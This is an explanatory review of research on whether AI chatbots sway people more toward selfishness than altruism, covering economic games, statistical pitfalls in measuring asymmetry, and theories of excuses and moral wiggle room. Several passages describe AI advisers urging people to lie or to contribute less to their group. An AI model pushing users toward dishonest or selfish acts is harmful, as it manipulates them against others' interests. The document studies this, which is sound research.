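# Do AI systems push people toward self-interest more easily than toward altruism?

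## What the question is and how an asymmetry is measured

Suppose an employer accidentally overpays an employee by $300, and the employee asks a chatbot whether to report it. The chatbot might argue for returning the money, or it might point out that the company is large, that payroll made the error and that nobody is likely to notice. Either reply could change what the employee does. Researchers who study AI persuasion have begun to ask whether the argument for keeping the money would have more effect, and more generally whether AI systems move people toward self-interest more easily than toward altruism.

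A *selfish push* is advice or argument that favours a person's own gain when it would leave others worse off or break a moral rule. A *prosocial push* favours helping others, cooperating or keeping to a moral rule when doing so would leave the person worse off. There is a *directional asymmetry* if comparable selfish and prosocial pushes differ in how far they move people, or for how long.

Few experiments have tested both directions, and their results disagree. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found that written AI advice to lie increased lying, but detected no effect of advice to be honest. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and longer-lasting effects from a chatbot that urged players to give their group less than from one that urged them to give more. But *The asymmetric effect of narratives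 on prosocial behavior* (Hillenbrand and Verrina, 2022), which used arguments written by people, found that arguments for sharing money increased giving, while arguments for keeping it did not reduce giving overall. The disagreement may come partly from differences in how people respond and partly from differences in how the studies measured it.

### Size, duration and resistance

The statement that selfish pushes "work better" conflates three claims: that they change behaviour more, that the change lasts longer, and that people argue back less, or refuse less often, when the advice suits their own interests.

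The push with the larger initial effect may not have the longer-lasting one. For example, a prosocial push might raise giving by two tokens in the first round of a game and have no effect in the third, while a selfish push lowers giving by one token in every round. Duration is also ambiguous when an adviser repeats the message every round, because the effect may continue even if each message influences only the round in which it arrives. To show that an effect outlasts the messages, researchers have to stop pushing and measure again later.

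Resistance is harder to interpret than either. It appears mostly in people's replies to the adviser, and a person can object at length and then give in, or agree politely and ignore the advice. So even if people objected less to selfish advice than to altruistic advice, the selfish advice may not have changed their behaviour more.

### The tasks, and what they leave mixed together

Most of the evidence comes from three small tasks and one personality measure.

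In the *dictator game*, one participant divides a sum of money between themselves and a recipient. The recipient has no say in the division and cannot reward or punish it, so the giver loses whatever they give. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred such experiments. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites those results, reporting that dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average and that around 64% of them gave something.

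In the *public goods game*, each member of a group chooses how much to keep and how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used a standard version in which four players hold 20 units each, and the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. Each unit paid in yields 1.6 units for the group but only 0.4 for the person who paid it. In a single round, a player therefore earns the most by keeping everything, while the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

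In the *private die-roll task*, participants roll a die where nobody else can see it and report the number. In the version relevant here, they are paid more for higher reports. *Foreign Language Effect on Dishonesty* explains that researchers cannot identify individual liars, but they know that honest reports from a large group would include each face about one time in six and average about 3.5.

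*Social value orientation* is how much a person weighs other people's payoffs when dividing money. To measure it, researchers ask participants to choose among a series of possible splits between themselves and someone else, then use those choices to classify each participant as a type, such as cooperative or individualistic. Researchers who measure it before the main task can check whether a push affects generous and ungenerous people differently.

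Of the three tasks, the dictator game comes closest to isolating self-interest. The die-roll task measures dishonesty, which often serves self-interest, as when the employee profits by staying silent about the $300, but can also serve other people. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) had participants report 20 die rolls, each time after seeing the number reported by a simulated partner. Participants won money only when the two numbers matched, which would happen about 3.3 times in 20 with honest reporting. For half of them, a win also sent a small donation to a charity. When the partner reported suspiciously high rolls, the median participant claimed five matches if a charity stood to gain and three if none did. With an honest partner the medians were four and three, a difference that chance could explain. Participants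 kept their own winnings in every condition, so none of this lying was purely altruistic, but the charity seems to have made it easier. Following advice to be honest in that setting would have meant less money for the charity. A finding that advice to lie works better than advice to tell the truth would therefore be about breaking a rule for profit, and applying it to altruism would require a further argument.

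Low contributions in a public goods game are also an imperfect measure of self-interest. Before their main experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had 616 participants play one round with computers programmed to play randomly, so no other person could benefit. Still, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their money, compared with about 47% when real groups later began playing. Much of what looks like generosity in this game may therefore be confusion about the payoffs. Researchers dispute how much, and the rival view is that many players are altruists who contribute less when others disappoint them. But an adviser who persuades players to contribute less may partly be helping them understand the payoffs.

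The opposite problem arises in games with a threshold, such as the one Møller and colleagues used, where players risk losing their earnings unless the pool reaches a target. If the group is one token short, a player who contributes that token protects their own money, so "give more" can be good advice even for a selfish player.

### The formulas, and why a study needs three groups

Take any outcome on which a higher number means more prosocial behaviour, such as tokens given. (For die rolls the scale has to run the other way, since higher reports suggest more lying.) The *baseline* is the average in a *control group*, whose members make the same choice without any push. Then:

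- selfish effect = baseline − result after the selfish push
- prosocial effect = result after the prosocial push − baseline
- asymmetry = selfish effect − prosocial effect

A positive asymmetry means that the selfish push moved people further.

A study that tests only pushes toward selfish behavior can show that they work, but not whether they work better than pushes toward prosocial behavior. Comparing its results with those of a separate study of prosocial pushes is risky, because the two studies will usually also differ in stakes, participants and wording.

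The control group is just as necessary, because without one researchers can't separate the effects of the two pushes. Suppose one group gives 4 tokens after a selfish push and another gives 5.5 after a prosocial push. The gap of 1.5 is the sum of the two effects. The selfish push caused the whole gap if people give 5.5 tokens without any push, and the prosocial push caused it if they give 4.

Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour does not solve this. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) warns that behaviour can shift between two measurements because people have grown used to the task. The shift is large in public goods games. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed players only their own earnings after each round, contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds, with no adviser involved. A before-and-after study would attribute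 that decline to a push toward selfishness, and a prosocial push that only slowed the decline would look like a failure.

Ideally, the control group also sees everything the other groups see except the push itself. Hillenbrand and Verrina showed all their participants, including those who read no arguments, the same graph of how earlier dictators had divided the money. Without the graph, an argument for selfishness might have worked by suggesting that most people are selfish.

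The baseline appears in both effects, with opposite signs, so the asymmetry equals twice the baseline minus the sum of the two pushed results. If the control group is half a token too generous by chance, the selfish effect grows by half a token, the prosocial effect shrinks by half a token, and the asymmetry grows by a whole token. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* describes the general problem in medicine, where comparing several treatments with one control group makes the comparisons depend on each other. One remedy is a larger control group. With a fixed number of participants and equal variability in all groups, the best split for estimating an asymmetry puts twice as many people in the control group as in each pushed group.

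### "One effect is significant and the other is not"

Researchers commonly argue for an asymmetry by testing each push separately against the control group. If the selfish push has a statistically significant effect (one that would be unlikely to appear by chance if the push did nothing) and the prosocial push doesn't, they conclude that people respond more to selfish advice.

The conclusion does not follow, as Gelman (2005) shows with an example in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10. The first effect is clearly significant and the second is clearly not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

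Gelman's figures are for two independent experiments. When both effects are measured against the same control group, the difference between them is less certain. With three groups of equal size and the same two estimates, the standard error of the difference rises from 14.1 to about 17.3, because an error in the baseline makes one effect look larger and the other smaller.

*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* examines a close variant of this reasoning, in which researchers test each group against its own starting point and conclude that the treatments differ if only one group's change is significant. The false alarm rate can reach 50%, instead of the nominal 5%. To see why, suppose two pushes have exactly equal effects, and each separate test has a 50% chance of detecting its effect. If the tests are independent, exactly one will be significant in half of all studies, and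 each of those studies will appear to have found an asymmetry.

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend comparing the two effects directly in a single test. Here, that means estimating the asymmetry itself and reporting its uncertainty. In a small study, the uncertainty range may well include zero, which leaves the question open and is not evidence that the two effects are equal.

### Correcting for unequal pushes and unequal room

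Even a well-estimated asymmetry can mislead if the pushes were unequal. In an invented example, players in a control group give an average of 5 of their 10 tokens. When one chatbot asks players to give two tokens fewer, the average falls to 4. When another asks for one token more, it rises to 5.5. The shift toward self-interest is twice as large, but this could reflect the larger request, since both groups moved half as far as they were asked.

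| | Selfish push | Prosocial push |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 |
| Size of the request | 2 fewer | 1 more |
| Result | 4 | 5.5 |
| Raw effect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effect per token requested | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect as a share of room to move | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The raw selfish effect is twice the prosocial one. But both effects equal 0.5 when divided by the size of the request, because players moved half as far as the chatbot asked in either direction. The example resembles Møller and colleagues' experiment, in which the selfish chatbot typically suggested giving two or three tokens fewer and the cooperative one suggested giving one more.

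This correction assumes that effects grow in proportion to requests, which may be false. People might ignore a request for five tokens but go halfway toward meeting a request for two. Experimenters can avoid the assumption by making the requests equal in size. The raw effect is still the right measure of how much a particular chatbot changed what a group received, whatever the reason.

The other correction divides each effect by the *room to move*, the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale that the push favors. With a baseline of 5, there are five tokens of room on each side, so the ratio is still two to one. If the baseline is 7 and the raw effects are still 1 and 0.5, the selfish push uses one of seven available tokens, about 14%. The prosocial push uses half a token out of three, about 17%, so it now has the larger effect.

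Economists already have a version of this for yes-or-no choices. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) compares studies by the *persuasion rate*, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and do not already behave as its sender wants. The calculation divides the raw effect by the share of people the message reached, and then by the share still left to convince. For example, if a mailing raises voter turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a laboratory everyone normally receives the message, so the raw effect is divided only by the share still left to convince.

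It is hard to decide where the scale ends. A dictator near the average gives about 2.8 points out of 10. If the prosocial end is giving everything away, a prosocial push has 7.2 points of room and a selfish push has 2.8. But Hillenbrand and Verrina's prosocial arguments were for an equal split, which leaves only 2.2 points of prosocial room. In the die-roll task, the honest end is a mean of 3.5, since nobody is asking participants to under-report. A group with a baseline mean of 4 can therefore move half a point towards honesty and two points towards dishonesty. Dividing by such a small distance also magnifies chance, so an error of 0.1 in the honest direction becomes 20% of the available room.

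Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, point out that the corrected figure can be read as the share of people persuaded only if there is "no backlash", meaning that the message makes nobody do the opposite of what it urges. Otherwise, the figure is only a lower bound on that share. The assumption looks doubtful for moral advice. An argument for keeping the $300 could convince some employees to keep it and disgust others into returning it, so the average effect could be near zero even though both groups changed their behavior.

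## Why selfish pushes might work better, and why they might not

How an employee responds to an argument for keeping the $300 depends on why they were inclined to return it. *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning* (Bénabou, Falk and Tirole, 2018) gives a formal theory of such arguments. An *exculpatory narrative* makes a selfish act look acceptable, for instance by playing down the harm, blaming the victim or denying responsibility. A *responsibilizing narrative* makes the act look less acceptable, for instance by appealing to what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Either kind can work without being true if the listener finds it plausible enough to change their mind about the harm.

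### A rule for when people help

In simplified form, a person helps when

concern for others × believed benefit + gain to self-image or reputation > cost

The believed benefit, *e*, runs from 0 to 1, and one can read it as the probability that helping does any good. Suppose the employee would pay up to $400 to spare somebody a certain harm, values looking honest at $100, and would lose $300 by returning the money. They return it if 400*e* + 100 is more than 300, which happens when they think the chance that keeping it would hurt someone is above 0.5.

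At a belief of 0.55, returning the money is worth $320 to the employee, who would return it. If a chatbot mentions that the company insures itself against payroll errors, the belief drops to 0.45, returning the money is worth only $280, and the employee keeps it. If the chatbot adds that a payroll clerk may have to make up the shortfall, the belief could rise back to 0.55, and the employee would return the money. A colleague who started at 0.8 would return it whether or not the chatbot mentioned the insurance.

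In the paper, a person chooses *a* (1 for helping, 0 for not helping) to maximise (*ve* − *c*)*a* + *μv̂*(*a*). Here *v* is their concern for others, *c* is the cost, *v̂*(*a*) is what observers infer about *v* from the act, and *μ* is how much the person cares about that inference. The observer can be the person's own later self, who remembers the act better than the motive. There are two types of people, and the uncaring type never helps. The caring type helps when *e* exceeds a threshold *e\**, which solves

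*He\** − *c* + *μ*(*H* − *M*) = 0

where *H* is the caring type's concern and *M* is the population average. The example fits if *H* is 400, the uncaring type's concern is 0, the two types are equally common and *μ* is 0.5. The image gain is then 0.5 × (400 − 200), or $100.

The one-line rule's biggest simplification of the paper is to treat that $100 as fixed. In the paper, it depends on what observers expect. If they expect caring people to return the money, keeping it makes the employee look uncaring. The image gain then doubles to $200, and the threshold falls to 0.25. For beliefs between 0.25 and 0.5, either pattern can sustain itself, and Bénabou and colleagues assume that people settle on the one where nobody helps, because both types prefer it.

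In a workplace that expects honesty, the employee at 0.45 returns the money unless they can repeat the excuse to others. Observers who hear the excuse can't tell a caring person who believes it from an uncaring one who is using it, so they assume average concern. Keeping the money and giving the excuse therefore nets $100 worth of reputation, compared with $80 (180 − 300 + 200) for returning the money and nothing for keeping it silently. An excuse can therefore work by protecting a person's reputation as well as by changing beliefs about harm.

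### Why the rule alone is symmetric

Lowering *e* by 0.1 takes $40 off the value of returning the money, and raising it by 0.1 adds $40, so the rule favours neither direction. An argument's effect on a group depends on how many people are close to the threshold on each side. Suppose 20 employees in a hundred hold beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6, and only five between 0.4 and 0.5. Even if everyone accepts both arguments equally readily, the excuse changes 20 decisions and the responsibility story changes five. If the numbers were swapped, the responsibility story would change more decisions.

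Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019) derive an extreme case of this in another version of *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*. They model a line of people, each of whom sees what the previous person did and may hear an argument from them. If caring people help by default, only excuses change behaviour, because everyone who might respond to a responsibility story is already helping. If caring people don't help by default, only responsibility stories change behaviour, though excuses still circulate because they protect reputations. On this account, a selfish push should work better among people who mostly behave well, and a prosocial push among people who mostly don't. Dividing by the room to move captures this only roughly, because the distance to the end of a scale doesn't measure how many people are close to changing their minds.

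Temptation does not settle the matter either. In the model, temptation can inflate the cost at the moment of choice. If giving up $300 feels like giving up $333, the employee at 0.55 keeps the money without any push. The algebra also allows impulsive generosity, though Bénabou and colleagues read the evidence as pointing mostly toward impulsive selfishness. Temptation moves the threshold, but whether that leaves more people exposed to the excuse or to the responsibility story depends on where their beliefs started.

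If listeners are fully rational, there is also a limit on how far arguments can shift their beliefs. Bénabou and colleagues note that beliefs after hearing arguments must average out to the belief listeners started with. For example, if listeners have a one-in-three chance of hearing something that lowers a belief from 0.55 to 0.35, what they hear otherwise must raise it to 0.65 on average. A listener who knew that a chatbot always argued for keeping the money would learn nothing from its arguments. One-sided advice can shift beliefs in a consistent direction only if listeners are unaware of the adviser's aim or unwilling to allow for it.

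### Wanting the excuse

People may be unwilling to discount an argument they would like to be true. Rabin (1995) writes in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, "We search our minds for excuses to avoid our obligations to ...", and adds that most of us do not search for excuses to take on obligations.

His model compares two people deciding whether to do something enjoyable that might harm others. One dislikes harming people the way she might dislike bad food. The other wants only her own enjoyment but obeys an internal rule against acting when harm is too likely. If their beliefs are the same and fixed, they can behave identically, but they respond differently when someone offers them information.

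Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enjoyment is worth 0.5, the harm counts as 1, and the chance of harm is 40%. The rule forbids acting when that chance is above 50%, and a free test would reveal whether the act is harmful. Without the test, the first person expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from acting. With it, she would act only in the harmless 60% of cases and expect 0.3, so she takes the test. The rule-follower is already allowed to act and gets the full 0.5 by staying ignorant. The test would reduce that to an expected 0.3, so she refuses it. If the chance of harm were 60%, she would want the test, because the rule would forbid acting without it and the test might show that the act is harmless.

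Someone like this looks for an argument when her conscience is keeping her from what she wants, and stops looking once she finds one. That would make selfish pushes stronger and longer-lasting. But this asymmetry is in the arguments people seek out, and it may not hold for arguments they are shown. Rabin concludes that unwelcome information can still change people's behaviour when it reaches them, and that outsiders can improve conduct by showing it to them. An experimenter who shows every participant a chatbot's message might therefore find no asymmetry, even if people at home steer their own chatbots toward excuses.

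The best-known evidence for this kind of avoidance comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid both $5. In a second version, the recipient's payoffs were hidden, so dictators didn't know which option was better for the recipient unless they clicked a button to find out. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the paper, report that 74% chose B when they could see all the payoffs, compared with 37% when the recipient's payoffs started out hidden and A was the worse option for the recipient. *Moral wiggle room* is the uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves as selfish.

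Clicking takes a little effort, so Larson and Capra had dictators open a folder whether they wanted to see the payoffs or avoid them. When the payoffs were visible, 78% of dictators chose generously, compared with 22% when they were hidden, but the study had only 54 students, including the recipients. The average effect across the literature is much smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled decisions by 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by choice* and found that 40% avoided easily available information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it.

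Not all of that ignorance is excuse-seeking. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, the rate fell sharply when ignorance was no longer the default, so some participants may not have been paying attention. Other researchers found no effect in Norwegian samples or when donations were at stake, and a few people seem to avoid learning the payoffs so that they won't be tempted to be less generous.

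Wiggle room seems to help a selfish adviser, who may only need to raise a doubt ("it probably comes out of some insurance fund"). But the 15.6 points could also be the effect of plain information that people cannot avoid, in which case a prosocial adviser who states who will lose the money might do just as well. The game doesn't test arguments for either choice, so it doesn't show which adviser would have more influence.

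### Following others, and the weight of bad news

In a group, an adviser can also try to change what people expect from each other. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked 44 participants in a public goods game how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three players. About half gave more when the others gave more, which is called *conditional cooperation*. These players still favored themselves, mostly giving somewhat less than the others' average. Roughly another 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave.

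Undercutting alone does not imply that telling players "the others are holding back" will lower contributions more than telling them "the others are being generous" will raise them. If everyone gives 80% of what they expect others to give, players who expect 10 tokens give 8. If a chatbot lowers their expectation to 8, they give 6.4, and if it raises it to 12, they give 9.6, so both pushes change contributions by 1.6 tokens. In the next round, everyone expects what their group gave in this one. The control group then gives 6.4, the selfish-push group about 5.1 and the prosocial-push group about 7.7. Contributions have fallen in all three groups, but the two pushes still have equal effects, now about 1.3 tokens each.

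There would be a real asymmetry only if people matched a cut in others' contributions more fully than a rise. That is plausible, but finding that people give a bit less than the average does not establish it. Burton-Chellew and Guérin offer a rival explanation for falling contributions, which is that players are learning how the payoffs work. On this view, selfish pushes have a clearer advantage because their effects last longer, since a player who has understood that keeping tokens earns more is unlikely to forget it in the next round.

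Bad news may also influence people more than good news. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Finkenauer and Vohs (2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning and impressions of other people, and concluded that bad events and information generally have larger and more lasting effects than comparable good ones. One report of a cheat in the group might therefore outweigh one report of a generous member.

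However, "bad" in that review means unpleasant or harmful, and a prosocial argument can also appeal to bad outcomes. "The clerk will have to cover the $300" is bad news and a reason to return the money. Under this principle, whichever adviser talks about harm or betrayal has the advantage. To separate the effect of negativity from the effect of selfishness, an experimenter would need four messages: a selfish and a prosocial argument about something bad, and one of each about something good.

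### What works against a selfish push

People also resist influence itself. Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) holds that when people feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose, they want to reassert it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what was urged. This applies to selfish and altruistic pushes alike, so it creates an asymmetry only if one kind feels more controlling, as moral demands plausibly do. Vu argues that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and encourages wilful ignorance, though the suggestion that a gentler approach would help still needs systematic testing. On the other hand, people may question the motives of an adviser that urges them to act selfishly.

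How the adviser phrases the push may matter more than its direction. Bénabou and colleagues contrast narratives, which give reasons and can persuade no matter who tells them, with imperatives, commands without reasons that work only from a source people trust. For example, suppose an employee will return the money only if the expected benefit is at least 0.6, and thinks any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If an adviser says "return it" only when the benefit exceeds 0.3, the benefit averages 0.65 in those cases, so the employee should obey. If the adviser says it every time, the average is 0.5, so the employee should ignore it.

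A chatbot that always urges generosity has little moral authority. If prosocial pushes tend to come as commands and selfish ones as reasons, chatbots with little moral authority will look better at promoting selfishness than altruism. Having both the prosocial and the selfish chatbot give reasons would remove that disadvantage.

The usual excuses also don't work against some motives for helping. Andreoni's work around 1990 gave economists the term *warm glow* for the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, whatever it achieves. If returning the money brings the employee $60 worth of that satisfaction, a belief of 0.45 still leaves the total at $340, and the insurance argument fails. But a warm glow also lowers the threshold, so the same argument may now work on someone with a weaker belief. Bénabou and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups voted on whether to kill a mouse,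 or destroy a charitable donation, in return for money. About 18% of participants refused the money even when their own vote could not affect the outcome. They may have acted on principle rather than for pleasure, but telling them "it makes no difference what you do" would not have changed their minds.

People may also resist a push because they don't want to look easily led. If this wish were equally strong for selfish and altruistic pushes, it would weaken both equally. To explain why arguments for keeping money did not reduce giving overall, Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that selfish arguments make people care less about looking generous, so looking easily led matters relatively more. Their earlier version, *The differential effect of narratives on prosocial behavior* (2018), suggested instead that people give a little extra to set themselves apart from the selfish person whose argument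 they have read. That motive should be weaker with a chatbot, which has no money of its own to keep.

An excuse for not helping can damage the reputation it was meant to protect. In a model by Bénabou and colleagues, people can search for reasons not to help, and how observers judge an excuse depends on how strong those reasons could turn out to be. If very strong reasons are plausible, caring people look for them too, so observers accept even a weak excuse. If most available reasons are weak, uncaring people search harder than caring ones, so even a good excuse makes observers suspicious.

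### What each mechanism predicts

None of these theories is about AI advisers, so the last two columns are mostly inference.

| Mechanism | Who moves | Direction it favours | How long | Does it matter that the adviser is an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses and responsibility stories | Caring people near the threshold | Whichever side has more people near it | As long as the new belief lasts | Little for reasons, more for commands |
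| Wanting the excuse | People whose conscience is in the way | Selfish, if people choose what they hear | Long, since they avoid counter-arguments | Yes, if they can keep asking for a better excuse |
| Moral wiggle room | People who would help if they knew the facts | Selfish if they can avoid the facts, prosocial if the adviser states them | Until the facts are plain | Only if "the chatbot told me to" works as an excuse |
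| Conditional cooperation | People who match what others give | Neither, unless they match cuts more than rises | Fades over rounds | Only if they doubt what an AI tells them about others |
| Greater weight of bad than good | Potentially anyone | Whichever push carries the bad news | Longer than for good news | No clear reason why it should |
| Resistance to being pushed | People who feel pressured, possibly in the opposite direction | Against the more controlling push, perhaps the moral one | While the pressure lasts | Yes, if an AI feels more or less controlling than a person |
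| Pleasure of giving | People who enjoy giving stay put | Against selfish pushes that play down the harm | As long as giving feels good | Probably not |
| Wish not to look easily led | People who care how they look, to themselves or others, resist | Against selfish pushes | While they are thinking about their image | Possibly, since a chatbot is not a selfish person to outdo |

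## Experiments on people influencing people

Economists compared selfish and prosocial influence well before chatbots could argue for either. In their experiments, participants received arguments from other people or learned what others had done. The most direct test, by Hillenbrand and Verrina, used arguments and found that those for generosity had more influence than those for selfishness. Studies of other people's examples have mostly found that selfish ones have more influence.

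### Stories for sharing and stories for keeping

Hillenbrand and Verrina ran their dictator game twice, with 282 participants in a laboratory in Bonn in 2018 and with 689 online in 2021. Another 591 people took part in follow-up experiments. Each dictator divided ten points, worth €10 in the laboratory and £2.50 online. In the laboratory, everyone decided as a dictator, and half learned afterwards that they were recipients and their decisions did not count.

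Dictators in the control group wrote the arguments, or "stories", when they explained their choices at the end of the experiment. Independent raters scored how convincing the stories were. Hillenbrand and Verrina picked high-scoring stories for an equal split and for giving nothing, then showed each new dictator two stories of the same kind. In one prosocial story, the writer wondered whether the other person needed the money just as much. In one selfish story, the writer needed the money and did not feel bad about keeping it, because the game was anonymous.

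A few days before the game, participants also completed a measure of social value orientation, which sorted nearly all of them into selfish and prosocial types. The table shows the average number of points each group gave away.

| | No story | Prosocial stories | Selfish stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, everyone | 2.76 | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Laboratory, selfish types | 0.62 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| Laboratory, prosocial types | 3.94 | 4.12 | 3.33 |
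| Online, everyone | 3.28 | 3.99 | 3.20 |
| Online, selfish types | 1.83 | 2.41 | 1.91 |
| Online, prosocial types | 3.95 | 4.47 | 3.73 |

Prosocial stories raised giving by 0.47 points in the laboratory, where the evidence was weak (p = 0.09), and by 0.71 points online, where it was strong (p = 0.0015). Selfish stories changed average giving by less than 0.1 points in both experiments.

The contrast is sharper when each shift is measured as a share of the room dictators had to move. The prosocial stories argued for giving five points, so online dictators had 1.72 points of room in that direction, and they moved 41% of the way. They had 3.28 points of room in the selfish direction and moved 2% of the way. In the laboratory, dictators moved 21% of the way in the prosocial direction and 0% in the selfish direction.

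Raters found the prosocial stories more convincing than the selfish ones, however. On a seven-point scale, they gave both online prosocial stories a 6 for convincingness and both online selfish stories a 4.7. The gap was smaller in the laboratory, where the prosocial stories averaged about 6.1 and the selfish ones about 5.6. Perhaps it is harder to make a good case for keeping everything, which would itself make people harder to push toward self-interest than toward altruism. But the stories were players' own explanations, only a sentence or two long, and a skilled advocate might have made the selfish case equally convincing.

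Hillenbrand and Verrina's main tests compare each kind of story with the control group, but finding one effect significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ in size. Combining the two effects from their regressions, which adjust for social value orientation and for the fact that nobody can give less than zero, gives an asymmetry of about −0.9 points in the laboratory and −0.6 online. The standard errors are roughly 0.6 and 0.4, so neither experiment alone rules out equal effects. Pooling the experiments gives about −0.7, with a 95% range from −1.4 to almost exactly zero.

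That estimate depends heavily on the control group, which in the online experiment took part on different days from the groups that read stories. If the control group's true average had been 3.6 instead of 3.28, the two kinds of story would have had equal effects. Somewhat reassuringly, the mix of selfish and prosocial types did not differ significantly between the groups. The results are decent evidence that prosocial stories work, but weaker evidence that they work better than selfish ones.

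### Who responded

Excuses may sway people who would otherwise help, and appeals to responsibility may sway people who would otherwise not. If so, selfish stories should have affected prosocial types most, and prosocial stories should have affected selfish types most. The laboratory results partly fit this prediction. Prosocial stories nearly tripled giving among selfish types and barely changed it among prosocial types. Selfish stories lowered giving among prosocial types by 0.6 points, but chance could explain a drop of that size.

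Surprisingly, selfish stories also nearly tripled giving among selfish types. The share of them who gave nothing fell from 79% without a story to 40% after reading reasons to give nothing. Selfish types gave only 0.62 points without a story, so they had little room to give less, but that does not explain why they gave more after reading one. The selfish types in the control group may have happened to be unusually stingy. They made up only about a third of 96 people, and in the online experiment selfish types who read no story gave 1.83 points, about the same as the laboratory's selfish types gave after reading either kind of story.

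Hillenbrand and Verrina's explanation of this split changed as their evidence did. Their first draft, *The differential effect of narratives* (2018), reported that selfish stories had no overall effect because prosocial types gave less and selfish types gave more. They suggested that any story about sharing might remind people that the choice is a moral one, or that people might compare themselves with the storyteller. By 2020, they preferred the second explanation, because a moral reminder would not make prosocial types less generous. They suggested that people want to match a generous storyteller and to do a little better than a selfish one.

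The split did not reappear in the later online experiment. Selfish stories had no significant effect on either type, and scores on a questionnaire about how much people compare themselves with others did not predict their responses to the stories. The published version instead explains the lack of an overall effect by people's wish not to look easily led.

### Testing the wish not to look easily led

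Hillenbrand and Verrina first checked whether the selfish stories had changed people's views of the choice by asking 179 people to rate how socially appropriate it was to split the money equally or to give nothing. Participants used a six-point scale and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. Without stories, the equal split scored 5.0 and giving nothing scored 3.3, a gap of 1.7 points. With selfish stories the scores were 4.5 and 3.6, which narrowed the gap to 0.9. Prosocial stories widened it to 3.0. The selfish stories made keeping the money look more acceptable, but they moved opinion less than the prosocial stories did.

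Another 101 people judged the dictators. They rated someone who gave nothing as more prosocial if that person had read selfish stories, as the theory of excuses predicts. But they also rated that person as more easily influenced, at 3.57 out of 7, compared with 3.16 for someone who gave nothing without reading a story. Following the prosocial stories similarly raised the influenceability score of a dictator who split the money equally, from 4.41 to 4.72.

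A penalty on both sides cannot by itself explain why only one kind of story worked, so Hillenbrand and Verrina also measured how much people care about looking prosocial and about looking influenceable. They asked 92 people to imagine being the dictator. Prosocial stories raised concern about looking prosocial from 3.92 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, and selfish stories seemed to lower it to 3.59. Concern about looking influenceable stayed at about 3.3 throughout. Their explanation requires this shift, because it gives the wish to look independent relatively more weight after selfish stories.

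The ratings are a problem for this explanation. Even after selfish stories, raters considered a dictator who gave nothing less influenceable (3.57) than one who split equally (4.19), so someone who cared only about looking independent should still have kept everything. Selfish stories did halve the advantage of keeping everything, from 1.25 points to 0.62, which could cancel the stories' other effects if people care enough about looking independent. But the people who reported their concerns only imagined the decision, while others divided the money.

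Hillenbrand and Verrina also point out that only 4% of dictators who read selfish stories mentioned them when explaining their choices. This is equally consistent with people being reluctant to seem influenced and with their not having thought much about the stories. Only 2% mentioned the prosocial stories, even though those did change behaviour. Hillenbrand and Verrina acknowledge that their evidence does not establish that the wish to look independent caused the result. An experimenter could test that by varying how gullible a person would look for following the advice and checking whether giving changed.

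### Examples set by other donors

Unlike an argument, an example tells people what somebody else did without giving them a reason to do the same. Croson and Shang (2008), in *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*, studied the effect of examples on 225 people who were renewing their membership of an American public radio station. Just before deciding how much to give, by phone or by post, each donor learned that another member had given either $75 or $180. Whether this was a higher or lower example depended on what the donor had given the year before.

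The 161 donors who heard about a gift larger than their last one gave $12.08 more than the previous year on average, and the 42 who heard about a smaller gift gave $24.05 less. Another 22 heard about a gift equal to their last one and gave $5.46 more. Because some examples were further from the donor's last gift than others, Croson and Shang also calculated the change per dollar of difference, which was about 26 cents when the example was lower and 10 cents when it was higher. They tested the difference between the two directions directly, which many studies don't do, and found it borderline significant.

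They explain the result with two forces. *N* is the pull towards what others give and *SI* is the pull of self-interest. A higher example sets the two against each other, so its effect is *N* − *SI*. With a lower example they work together, and the effect is *N* + *SI*. If the second effect is twice the first, then

*N* + *SI* = 2(*N* − *SI*), and so *N* = 3*SI*

By this rough calculation, the wish to conform is three times as strong as self-interest, even though the lower example has twice the effect.

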